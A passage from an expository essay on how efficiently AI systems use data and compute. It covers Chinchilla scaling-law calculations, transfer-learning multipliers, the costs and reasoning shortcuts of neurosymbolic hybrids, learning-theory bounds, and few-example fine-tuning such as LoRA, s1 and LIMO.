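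The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by α percent of its value, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β percent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large trained with the same compute.

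The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the formula. They got α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, each with a standard error of 0.02. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the old ones implied about 70, which was inconsistent with Chinchilla's own design.

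With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Multiplying the size term by α and the data term by β gives about 0.028 in both cases, so the model is almost exactly at the optimum.

### Trading parameters for data

We can now use the law to work out how far a larger network can make up for scarce data, which was the question from the human comparison.

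Training a model on less data than is compute-optimal takes more compute to reach the same loss, because the model has to be larger. The scaling law has one loss term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with data. If the size term is 1 unit at the optimum, the data term is 0.34/0.28, or 1.21 units. Halving the data multiplies the data term by 2^0.28, which raises it to 1.47 units. To keep the loss the same, the size term has to fall by the same 0.26 units, to 0.74. That takes (1/0.74)^(1/0.34), or about 2.4 times as many parameters. The larger model processes half as many tokens, so compute rises by a factor of 1.2.

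Halving the data again takes much more compute, because less of the size term is left to remove. The table shows the same calculation for smaller amounts of data, with both sets of constants.

| Data used | Parameters (2022 constants) | Compute (2022 constants) | Parameters (2024 constants) | Compute (2024 constants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
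| one quarter | 12.5 times | 3.1 times | 17 times | 4.3 times |
| one eighth | about 12,000 times | about 1,500 times | impossible | impossible |

A larger model can make up for only a limited cut in data, because the size term cannot fall below zero, its value for an infinitely large model. The data term can therefore rise by at most 1 unit, from 1.21 to 2.21, which allows an 8.5-fold cut in data. With the 2024 constants, the limit is 7.1-fold. A and B drop out of the calculation, so the limit is the same for small and large compute-optimal models.

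This calculation underlies Dwarkesh Patel's view that size alone cannot close the data gap with people. He wrote that infinite parameters would reduce the data needed only by "a factor of ~10". *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a model would have to be 15 times larger to match the size of a brain. By the 2022 constants, that increase would cut the data needed about fourfold, while the gap is at least 50,000-fold.

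Patel's figure assumes a compute-optimal starting point, but developers often deliberately depart from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that current practice goes as far as 2,000 tokens per parameter. A model trained at that ratio has about a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data of a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

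Its size term is large, so extra parameters can reduce the loss more. With the 2022 constants, a model five times as large could reach the same loss with about a 24th of the data and a fifth of the training compute, but running it would take five times as much compute per token. A model 15 times as large would need about a 55th of the data, and an infinitely large one about a 200th. Part of the apparent waste of data is therefore a deliberate choice to keep running costs down. But even a 200-fold saving is far smaller than Patel's gap.

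These calculations apply the formula to very large models trained on very little data, where it is least reliable. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with hundreds of training runs and found its worst errors where N and D were most out of balance. The formula treats size and data as independent, but in the runs more data also made extra parameters more useful. The paper corrects this by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power. Keeping the loss constant still requires keeping that sum constant, so the same algebra applies with new exponents. Infinite parameters would then reduce the data needed 7.7-fold on one of the paper's two main sets of runs and 2.7-fold on the other, so the corrected formula still does not support the idea that size can replace data.

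Extra parameters can also make a model worse. Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate of the number of words a person meets by adulthood. With ordinary training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, because it fitted the peculiarities of its small dataset. With a penalty on large parameter values up to 30 times stronger than usual, the loss fell steadily as models grew, toward a limit set by the data. The size term in the fitted loss also shrank much faster than in the Chinchilla fit, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the first increases in size.

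### A better learner, and two ways of counting data

Suppose a new training method let a model learn as much from each token as it now learns from k tokens, in a single pass and with the same number of operations per token. The data term would become B/(kD)^β. A model of the same size would reach the same loss with D/k tokens, so its training would take k times less compute. The optimal model size for that loss would not change. With k = 10, data and compute would both fall tenfold. Enlarging a compute-optimal model, by any amount, cannot cut the data it needs for the same loss that much.

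The saving depends on the number of operations per token. If the new method did r times as much computation on each token, total compute would fall only by a factor of k/r, and it would rise if r were larger than k.

Whether a method saves compute also depends on whether it reduces the number of distinct tokens or the number of tokens processed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) labels these U and D, respectively. Comparisons between models and people concern U. The Chinchilla law does not separate the two, because Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they used and every token was new to the model.

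Repeating the data reduces only U, and so does imagined experience of the kind EfficientZero V2 uses. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of models trained separately on the same data, also reduces only U, since ten models of equal size take ten times the compute of one.

Repetition also has diminishing returns. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a common model of this, in which the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially. If R is the number of passes after the first and R* is a fitted constant, the data are worth as much as this number of fresh tokens:

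U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The total cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), however large R becomes, while compute keeps growing in proportion to 1 + R. Even this is optimistic, since Kim and colleagues found that too many passes raise the loss.

### How much data pretraining replaces

Transfer learning also saves distinct data, but only from the target task. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much English text helps a model learn the programming language Python. They trained some models on Python alone and others on text first and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

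D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters. By this estimate, pretraining on text was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues report about 1,000 times for the same case, based on their measured curves, so the formula's estimate is too low by about a factor of two here.

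With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only to about 215 million characters, and the multiplier falls from 475 to 72. This is probably because English can teach a model only what it shares with Python, such as the wording of comments and function names, and a model trained on more Python has already learned more of that. When Python was abundant, pretraining hurt small models, which never caught up with small models trained from scratch, even on 10 or 100 times the data that should have been nearly enough. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and suggest that pretraining may leave a network in a state from which it adapts badly, though they did not test whether better settings would fix the problem.

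Pretraining on more closely related data helps more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on D_F fell to 0.096. For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula then gives a multiplier of about 1,800. Because the exponent is smaller, the advantage also fades faster as the amount of Python data grows.

All of these multipliers measure data. Hernandez and colleagues found that fine-tuning took less compute than training from scratch when Python was scarce, but they state that this comparison leaves out the compute used for pretraining. Their pretraining text held 24 billion characters, about 170 times the 142 million characters of Python it replaced in the worked case. With one training pass over each, pretraining would save compute only if about 170 such tasks shared the model.

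### What later work has changed

Newer studies support the finding that larger models benefit more from pretraining. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports 300 fine-tuning runs on particle-physics data with twelve model sizes, in which the benefit of its best pretraining mixture grew with model size. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies scarce data mixed into a large general collection. Larger models again benefited more from the scarce data, and with the general data mixed in, the scarce data could be repeated more times before the repetition did harm.

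The exact form of the law is less certain. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses another formula, in which the loss is (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E, where p is the amount of pretraining data plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and G is a gap that pretraining never closes. Solving this for the equivalent amount of target data gives a multiplier that depends on p but not on f, so pretraining would multiply a large target dataset by as much as a small one. This conflicts with what Hernandez and colleagues measured. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) also reports, as they did, that pretraining helps most when target data are scarce. It describes a "rectified" law as well, in which fine-tuning improves slowly at first and follows a power law only later. The worked case is therefore better as an illustration than as a forecast for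 other tasks.

As the benefit of transfer shrinks, training from scratch eventually becomes the better choice. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of 774 training runs in more than 400 languages, estimates when this happens for a developer choosing between fine-tuning an existing multilingual model and training a new one. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also counts the compute needed to run the model. A model that sees specialist data only during fine-tuning must be larger to match one that saw it during pretraining. Over many uses, the smaller model therefore needs less compute in total, even if adapting it to the specialist data took more.

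Theory does not yet explain these measurements. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, study a much simpler learner than a neural network and ask when transfer improves the rate at which error falls. They note that earlier theory had shown that transfer can help, but had not established when it gives a strictly better rate than either dataset alone. This matters for compute because the savings from a better rate grow with scale, while a constant advantage saves the same factor at every scale.

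### Whether another learner would follow another curve

Patel concludes from the limit on parameters that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". The law cannot prove this, because a person lies far outside the range of the fitted runs. If each synapse counts as a parameter, 200 million words give a brain about one token for every 750,000 parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit, because the losses were far higher than the formula could account for. Ordinary networks seem to do even worse with so few tokens per parameter than the law predicts, which makes Patel's conclusion more plausible. Even if Patel is right, a system that learns from less data may not need less compute.

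*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that extremely large networks could do well in that region if developers trained them with very high learning rates on small, diverse, carefully filtered datasets. The essay predicts that this would save both data and compute. If this worked, the Chinchilla law would describe only one way of training, and its limit of 8.5 would not apply to the new method.

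Scaling theory also gives a reason to expect smaller gains. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) notes that most explanations of scaling laws point to the data. Text contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, so a model has to read more and more text to find each new pattern worth learning. Because any learner would face the same tail, one that needed fewer examples of each pattern might reduce the data required by a constant factor, but the scaling exponent would stay the same.

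The clearest evidence against a fixed exponent comes from chemistry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained several kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. If a molecule turns, the forces turn with it. The ordinary network had to learn this from examples, while the others had it built in to varying degrees. The data exponent was 0.31 for the ordinary network and 0.75 for the one with the most detailed treatment of rotation, and the parameter exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

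The compute exponent rose from 0.14 for the ordinary network to 0.40 for the network with built-in symmetry. Halving the error would take about 130 times as much compute with the ordinary network, but less than 6 times as much with the symmetric one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried teaching the symmetry to the ordinary network by penalizing violations during training, but this did not change its compute exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models of materials, with a parameter exponent of 0.383 for a network with built-in symmetry and 0.120 for a transformer, the standard design for language models.

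So built-in knowledge can change the slope, and its advantage can grow with scale, contrary to what Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used models small enough to train on a single graphics chip, and they cite an earlier study in which ordinary networks matched symmetric ones when given enough compute and extra rotated examples. Rotational symmetry is also an unusually good rule to build in, because it holds exactly for every molecule. Nobody has found an equally exact and broad rule for ordinary language.

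## What theory says about adding rules and solvers

A logical rule is built-in knowledge, like the rotational symmetry in the chemistry networks. Learning theory shows why a correct rule reduces the data a learner needs. It gives no similar guarantee for compute, because applying a rule also takes computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Researchers who build hybrids state the efficiency claim cautiously. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reports the discussions of a working group at an October 2026 workshop of CNRS, the French national research center. Under the paper's "research hypothesis", explicit logical knowledge "could reduce what a neural model must learn", and so allow smaller models and less training data. The paper suggests this could help in applications that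 do not need a full general-purpose model, or with models distilled from larger ones.

### Four ways to combine networks and symbols

The loosest combination is a network that calls a solver. A language model translates a question into a formal language, the solver works out what follows, and the system turns the result into an answer. This takes no further training if the model already translates well, but if it mistranslates the question, the solver correctly answers the wrong one. Developers can also train a network through a solver. Marra and colleagues describe one method that estimates how the network should change by calling the solver again on altered inputs, so each training step takes several solver runs.

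Another design puts the rules into the training loss. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, explain it with an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and only then. One network estimates the chance of a burglary from video, another the chance of an earthquake from a seismic sensor, and a third predicts the alarm from both. Training adds a penalty for breaking the rule:

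total loss = ordinary loss + μ × (−ln P)

P is the probability that the three predictions together satisfy the rule, and μ sets how much the rule counts. Suppose the networks give 10% for a burglary, 20% for an earthquake and 90% for the alarm. If we treat the three as independent, P is 0.32 and the penalty is 1.13. Lowering the alarm to 5% raises P to 0.70 and cuts the penalty to 0.36. Developers can discard the rule after training, so the network takes no more compute to run than if it had been trained without the rule. But it can still violate the rule on new inputs, because the penalty only discouraged violations during training.

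Neural predicates give a firmer guarantee. A predicate is a statement about some input, such as "this video shows a burglary", and a neural predicate is one whose probability comes from a network. The alarm then needs no network of its own. The system calculates its probability from the rule, as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, and can never contradict the rule. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built a programming language on this idea. To answer a question, DeepProbLog does the following:

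1. It collects every fact and rule that the question depends on, and runs the networks to get the probabilities.
2. It rewrites them as one logical formula.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.
4. It feeds the probabilities through the circuit to get the probability of the answer.

During training, the system also calculates how much the answer would change with each probability. It passes these figures back to the networks, which then learn in the usual way.

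The fourth design, which Duggan and colleagues used for their Towers of Hanoi robot, learns a symbolic model of what each action requires and what it changes. A planner then uses the model to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This moves much of the computation from training to running. The search is easy for Hanoi because three blocks have only 27 legal arrangements and each extra block triples the number. Ten blocks have 59,049, which a laptop can search in an instant. A kitchen has far more possible states, and nobody has a complete list of them.

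### Why rules can save data

The standard argument treats learning as a choice among candidate answers, called hypotheses. Let H be the set of candidates and |H| their number. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, give a bound on the number of training examples m that is enough to choose safely:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the highest error rate we will accept, and δ is the highest probability we will accept of exceeding that rate. The bound assumes the learner finds a candidate that fits every example.

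The proof starts with one candidate whose error rate is above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this chance to be at most δ gives the bound.

Suppose a doctor's decision depends on 20 yes/no questions, and we accept 5% for both ε and δ. If we know that the right rule is a conjunction, such as "fever and no rash", then the answer to each question must be yes, must be no, or does not matter (Vempala, 2023, *PAC Learning*). That makes 3²⁰ candidate rules, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of this number is about 22, so about 500 examples are enough.

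Without that knowledge, the learner has to consider every possible function. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, and a function can assign yes or no to each set independently. The number of candidates is then about 2 to the power of a million, and the bound rises to about 14.5 million examples, 14 times the number of possible inputs. The bound is loose here, but if all inputs are equally likely, a learner that can assume nothing still has to see about 90% of them to be right 95% of the time, because it can only guess on the rest.

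Small hints save few examples because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A rule that excludes half of the candidates saves ln 2/0.05, or about 14 examples. But if an expert tells us which five of the 20 questions can matter, the bound for conjunctions falls from 500 to 170 examples.

A wrong rule is worse than none. If a sixth question also matters, the expert has excluded the right answer, and no amount of data will recover it. The CNRS paper likewise notes that, in practice, incorrect or over-strict constraints can make a system perform worse. Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* gives a different bound for cases where no candidate fits perfectly. Under that bound, we would need about 5,100 examples instead of 500 to be 95% sure that every conjunction's training error is within 5 percentage points of its true error.

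The bound is a poor guide to how much data a rule would save in training a neural network. A small network for reading handwritten digits may have 44,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, they allow 2 to the power of 1.4 million different networks, and the bound gives a requirement of nearly 20 million examples. Such networks read digits well after training on 60,000. Training evidently favors some networks over others, and a rule that excludes only networks that training would never have reached does not reduce the number of examples needed.

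Narrowing the set of candidates can also increase the compute needed. Suppose the right answer is yes whenever a case meets all the conditions on at least one of three checklists. With 20 questions, there are at most 3⁶⁰ possible sets of three checklists, so about 1,400 examples are enough. But Mohri notes that finding checklists that fit the examples becomes intractable as the number of questions grows, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

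A larger set of candidates avoids the difficulty. We can rewrite any three checklists as one long list of requirements, each of which a case can meet in up to three ways. A learner can find such a list quickly by starting with every possible requirement and crossing out those that a positive example violates. By Mohri's generous count there are 64,000 requirements, and the bound comes to almost 900,000 examples. In this case, the narrower assumption of three checklists cuts the data by a factor of more than 600 but makes the computation far harder.

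### Adding handwritten digits

The usual test case for neural predicates is adding digits shown in images. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on pairs of images labeled only with their sum, not with the individual digits. The program contains one neural predicate, which reads a digit, and one rule, which defines the result as the sum of the two digits.

If the label is 7, eight pairs of digits could explain it, from 0 and 7 to 7 and 0. The probability of the label is the total over all eight:

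P(7) = p₁(0)p₂(7) + p₁(1)p₂(6) + … + p₁(7)p₂(0)

Suppose the network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being a 5, and the second a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 2. The probability that the digits add up to 7, P(7), is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. A small increase in the first image's probability of being a 3 raises P(7) by 0.7 times that increase, compared with 0.3 times for a 5. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3, although nobody has labeled that image.

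An ordinary network has to learn 19 possible sums from the pictures alone. DeepProbLog learned faster, and with a small change to the program it could add longer numbers without more training.

The rule removes the need to label single digits, but labels that give only a sum carry less information about each image. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reports a theorem in which the number of examples needed to read digits with error ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where k is the number of images in each sum. At 5% error, that factor is 20 for single labeled digits and 400 for pairs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real training usually needs far fewer examples. Even so, the rule may increase the number of examples needed while saving the work of labeling single digits.

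The amount of computation also depends on how the rule is written. Two ten-digit numbers take 20 images, one per digit, which have 10²⁰ possible readings. Up to ten billion pairs of numbers can have the same sum, so listing them all is impractical. *Π-NeSy* (2025) reports that several hybrid systems represent every possible sum this way, and that their computation grows exponentially with the number of digits.

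A program can add long numbers as children do, column by column, carrying the one. For each column it needs only the probabilities that the columns to the right produced the correct digits with a carry and without one. Once we fix the incoming carry and one digit, the label determines the other digit. That leaves at most 20 products per column, or 200 for ten-digit numbers. The result is exact, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the numbers.

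Both programs contain the same knowledge of arithmetic. They differ because a person noticed that a single carry is the only information needed from the previous columns to compute the next one. Many useful rules have no such convenient form.

### What symbolic inference costs

Weighted model counting means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that satisfy a formula. Thirty yes/no facts already have about a billion combinations. Marra and colleagues note that exact counting is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any solution, because the count also answers that question. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that even estimating the quantities used for training can be intractable, though this gets easier as training proceeds. Rules in first-order logic,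 which can refer to "every" or "some" object, are much harder still.

Compiling the formula into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does, lets a system do much of the computation once and reuse the result. Evaluating the circuit then takes time proportional to its size. But in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula, and the system may run out of memory before producing any answer.

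Hybrids also use current hardware inefficiently. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed six hybrids on a computer with a modern graphics chip. The six included LINC, which hands logical questions to a solver, and AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems. The symbolic and probabilistic steps took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, they took 64% of the time but did only 19% of the arithmetic, so the neural part did about seven times as many operations per second.

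Graphics chips are good at multiplying large matrices, where thousands of processors do the same thing to neighboring numbers. A solver follows one branch after another and fetches data from scattered places in memory. In tests by Wan and colleagues, matrix multiplication reached 97% of the chip's computing throughput, while logic operations reached 15%. A FLOP count can therefore understate the time and hardware a hybrid needs. Wan and colleagues also found that the symbolic steps scale worse than language models on harder problems, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially.

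They propose a special processor that would sit beside the graphics chip. They estimate it would run the six systems 12 to 50 times faster and use a few hundred times less energy than existing chips. This suggests that the systems take so much time and energy partly because they are poorly matched to today's hardware. A faster chip would not change the exponential growth, so it would only make somewhat larger problems feasible.

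### Ways to cut the cost

One remedy is to approximate the answer, either by sampling some of the combinations instead of adding up all of them, or by tightening an upper and a lower bound until time runs out. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* finds that a constant number of samples is enough for strong guarantees on the training signal if they are drawn, with the right probabilities, from combinations that obey the rules. Finding such combinations can itself be difficult.

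Approximation works better in training, which can tolerate some noise, than at run time, when one broken rule may spoil the output. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) reports that existing hybrids either guarantee that the output obeys the rules but fail on large problems, or handle large problems without that guarantee. In finding routes across a 30 × 30 game map, the exact methods ran out of time, and the approximate ones produced a valid path in less than 7% of cases.

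Their own method, CASPER, produced a valid path every time. It works through the network's choices in order, and whenever the most probable option would break a rule, it shifts the probabilities until the most probable permitted option ranks first. If a shape must be yellow and the network gives yellow 30%, another color 50% and a third 20%, CASPER changes the first two to about 40% each, with yellow slightly ahead. It compiles the rules beforehand so that each choice depends only on earlier ones, which avoids having to add up every combination of choices. But compiling involves checking combinations of rules for conflicts, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially when many rules involve the same choice. An answer that obeys the rules can also still be wrong, and on Sudoku Konathala and colleagues got the correct grid 66% of the time.

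KLay, one of the tools in the CNRS paper, rearranges a circuit into layers whose operations a graphics chip can perform at the same time. This can make each evaluation much faster, but the circuit still has to be built and has to fit in memory.

Amortized inference avoids repeating the symbolic calculation for every question. *A-NeSI* (2022) uses the rules to generate artificial examples, then trains a network to predict the answers that exact inference would have given. Later questions need only a quick run of that network. This saves compute overall when there are many similar questions, but it adds another training run, and the network can be wrong on questions unlike its training examples. For long additions, A-NeSI also has a symbolic filter that rejects any digit that could not lead to the correct sum. The filter's computation grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, but a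 person had to design it for addition.

Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. They cite work on protein design in which a simplified training method handled thousands of interacting amino acids, while an exact solver still made the final predictions. They recommend choosing an algorithm that suits the problem and measuring how it scales. This is reasonable advice, but it means the compute saving has to be established separately for each kind of task.

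### When the symbols get the wrong meaning

A hybrid system can satisfy every rule and still misclassify its inputs. Suppose we train one on sets of three digit images, with only the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as a set of learned concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

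More data of the same kind may not help. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian. During training it learns only whether the right decision was to stop or go. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will always make the right decision, so even training on every possible scene would not correct the mistake. In an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the same network will drive at pedestrians.

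The number of such mistakes can be very large. With three yes/no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), there are eight possible scenes, of which six mean stop and two mean go. If a network can confuse any scene with any other that leads to the same decision, there are 6⁶ × 2², or 186,624, ways for it to make the right decision every time, and only one of them identifies every scene correctly. Restricting the network can greatly reduce the number of these shortcuts. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network that reads both bits at once has 15 shortcuts, while one that reads each bit separately in the same way has only one, which is to swap 0 and 1.

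In ordinary digit addition, a network can get every training sum right only by reading the digits correctly, provided the same network reads each image separately and the sums cover all pairs of digits. This is because two images of the same digit add up to twice that digit, which identifies it. A few sums are not enough. If the data contain just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right.

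Shortcuts do no harm if we only need correct answers on the original task. They matter for efficiency because much of the hoped-for saving comes from learning a concept once and reusing it with other rules, and a network that has learned the wrong concept has to be retrained.

Most fixes for reasoning shortcuts take human work. People can label the concepts directly, though Marconato and colleagues say this is usually too expensive, or they can add rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, where two concepts can be swapped without breaking any rule, and describes a procedure that adds constraints until only one interpretation is possible. In the car example, though, any rule that separates red lights from pedestrians has to refer to a situation where they require different decisions, and someone has to collect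 examples of that situation.

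## Experiments in adapting a pretrained model with few examples

Two studies in 2025 each found that training on about a thousand examples greatly improved a pretrained language model's performance in mathematics. They support the claim that adaptation takes little compute, but both started with a model that had already taken an enormous amount of compute to pretrain.

### Three ways to adapt a model

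Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Like pretraining, it takes about six operations per parameter per token, and it produces a new model as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that full fine-tuning of GPT-3 takes 1.2 terabytes of memory during training and 350 gigabytes of storage for every task.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction. Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. One such matrix W in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

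W′ = W + BA

B has 12,288 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 12,288 columns. With r = 4, each holds 49,152 numbers, so LoRA trains 98,304 numbers instead of the 151 million in W, about 1,500 times fewer. The product BA is as large as W, but every row of it is a mixture of the four rows of A, so it can express only fairly simple changes to W.

Hu and colleagues guessed that simple changes would be enough to adapt a model. They corrected only some of GPT-3's matrices, which reduced the number of trained parameters 10,000-fold and matched or exceeded the results of full fine-tuning. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Developers can also add the correction BA to the original matrix W after training, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

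LoRA reduces compute by much less than 10,000-fold. It avoids only two of the six operations per parameter, the ones that calculate how each parameter should change, because the error must still pass back through the whole network to reach the corrections. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that LoRA uses slightly more than two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning. The main benefit is that training needs less memory and therefore fewer chips.

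Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium datasets, provided it adjusted every layer. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than LoRA's thin matrices could store. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) report in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so two adapted models with the same score may still differ in other respects.

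In-context learning needs no training. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. Reading the examples takes about 2 × N × k operations for every question, where N is the number of parameters and k is the length of the examples in tokens. One epoch of full fine-tuning on the same examples takes 6 × N × k operations, but only once. After three questions, the prompt has used as much compute as the training would have, unless the software stores the processed examples and reuses them. Long prompts also take up part of the limited amount of text a model can handle at once.

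### A thousand examples of reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used one of Google's Gemini models to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted items and any question that the Qwen model or a smaller version of it could already solve. From the rest they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning. Only 53.6% of the answers in the final set were correct, which they accepted because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

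Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for strong American high school students, rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems).

A technique called budget forcing let the model solve two more problems, raising its score to 56.7%. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop signal and inserts the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work and corrects a mistake. This part of the gain comes from more compute at run time.

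In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 problems, with solutions from people and several models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting score differs from the s1 study's because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, with some randomness in the answers, while Muennighoff and colleagues took a single attempt without randomness.

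Both studies attribute much of the gain to careful selection. In the s1 study, training on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the same pool gave 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the chosen set. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 chip-hours. A large dataset of unsuitable solutions can evidently do harm. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on 100,000 examples from a public collection, its AIME score fell to 6.5%, well below where it started.

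Later work casts doubt on how much the selection matters. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, found that training on a specially constructed small dataset instead of a random one changed accuracy by only about one percentage point when R1 had written all the solutions. They needed at least 500 examples with reasonably long reasoning, but the area of mathematics made little difference. The AIME is also such a small test that the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem, and Muennighoff and colleagues' confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The evidence for the large gain over the base model is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of datasets.

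### Whether the examples teach or only elicit

According to both studies, just a thousand examples could be enough to get a model to do competition mathematics because it had already gained the ability in pretraining, and the examples only showed it how to use that ability.

The best evidence is an experiment in which Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, on the same 817 examples. It has the same design and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data contained less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. Transfer largely failed because the older model's pretraining had not covered the target domain well enough.

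The newer model had also been trained well beyond pretraining before it saw the thousand examples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes further training on over a million examples, including step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, followed by reinforcement learning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to measure how much information adaptation adds. They looked for the shortest program that could reach a given score with access to a pretrained model. A program's length included its code and any compressed examples, prompts or LoRA matrices, but not the model. On school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. The best score with a 7-billion-parameter model was 67.6% after pretraining and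 1.1% when the same network started from random parameters.

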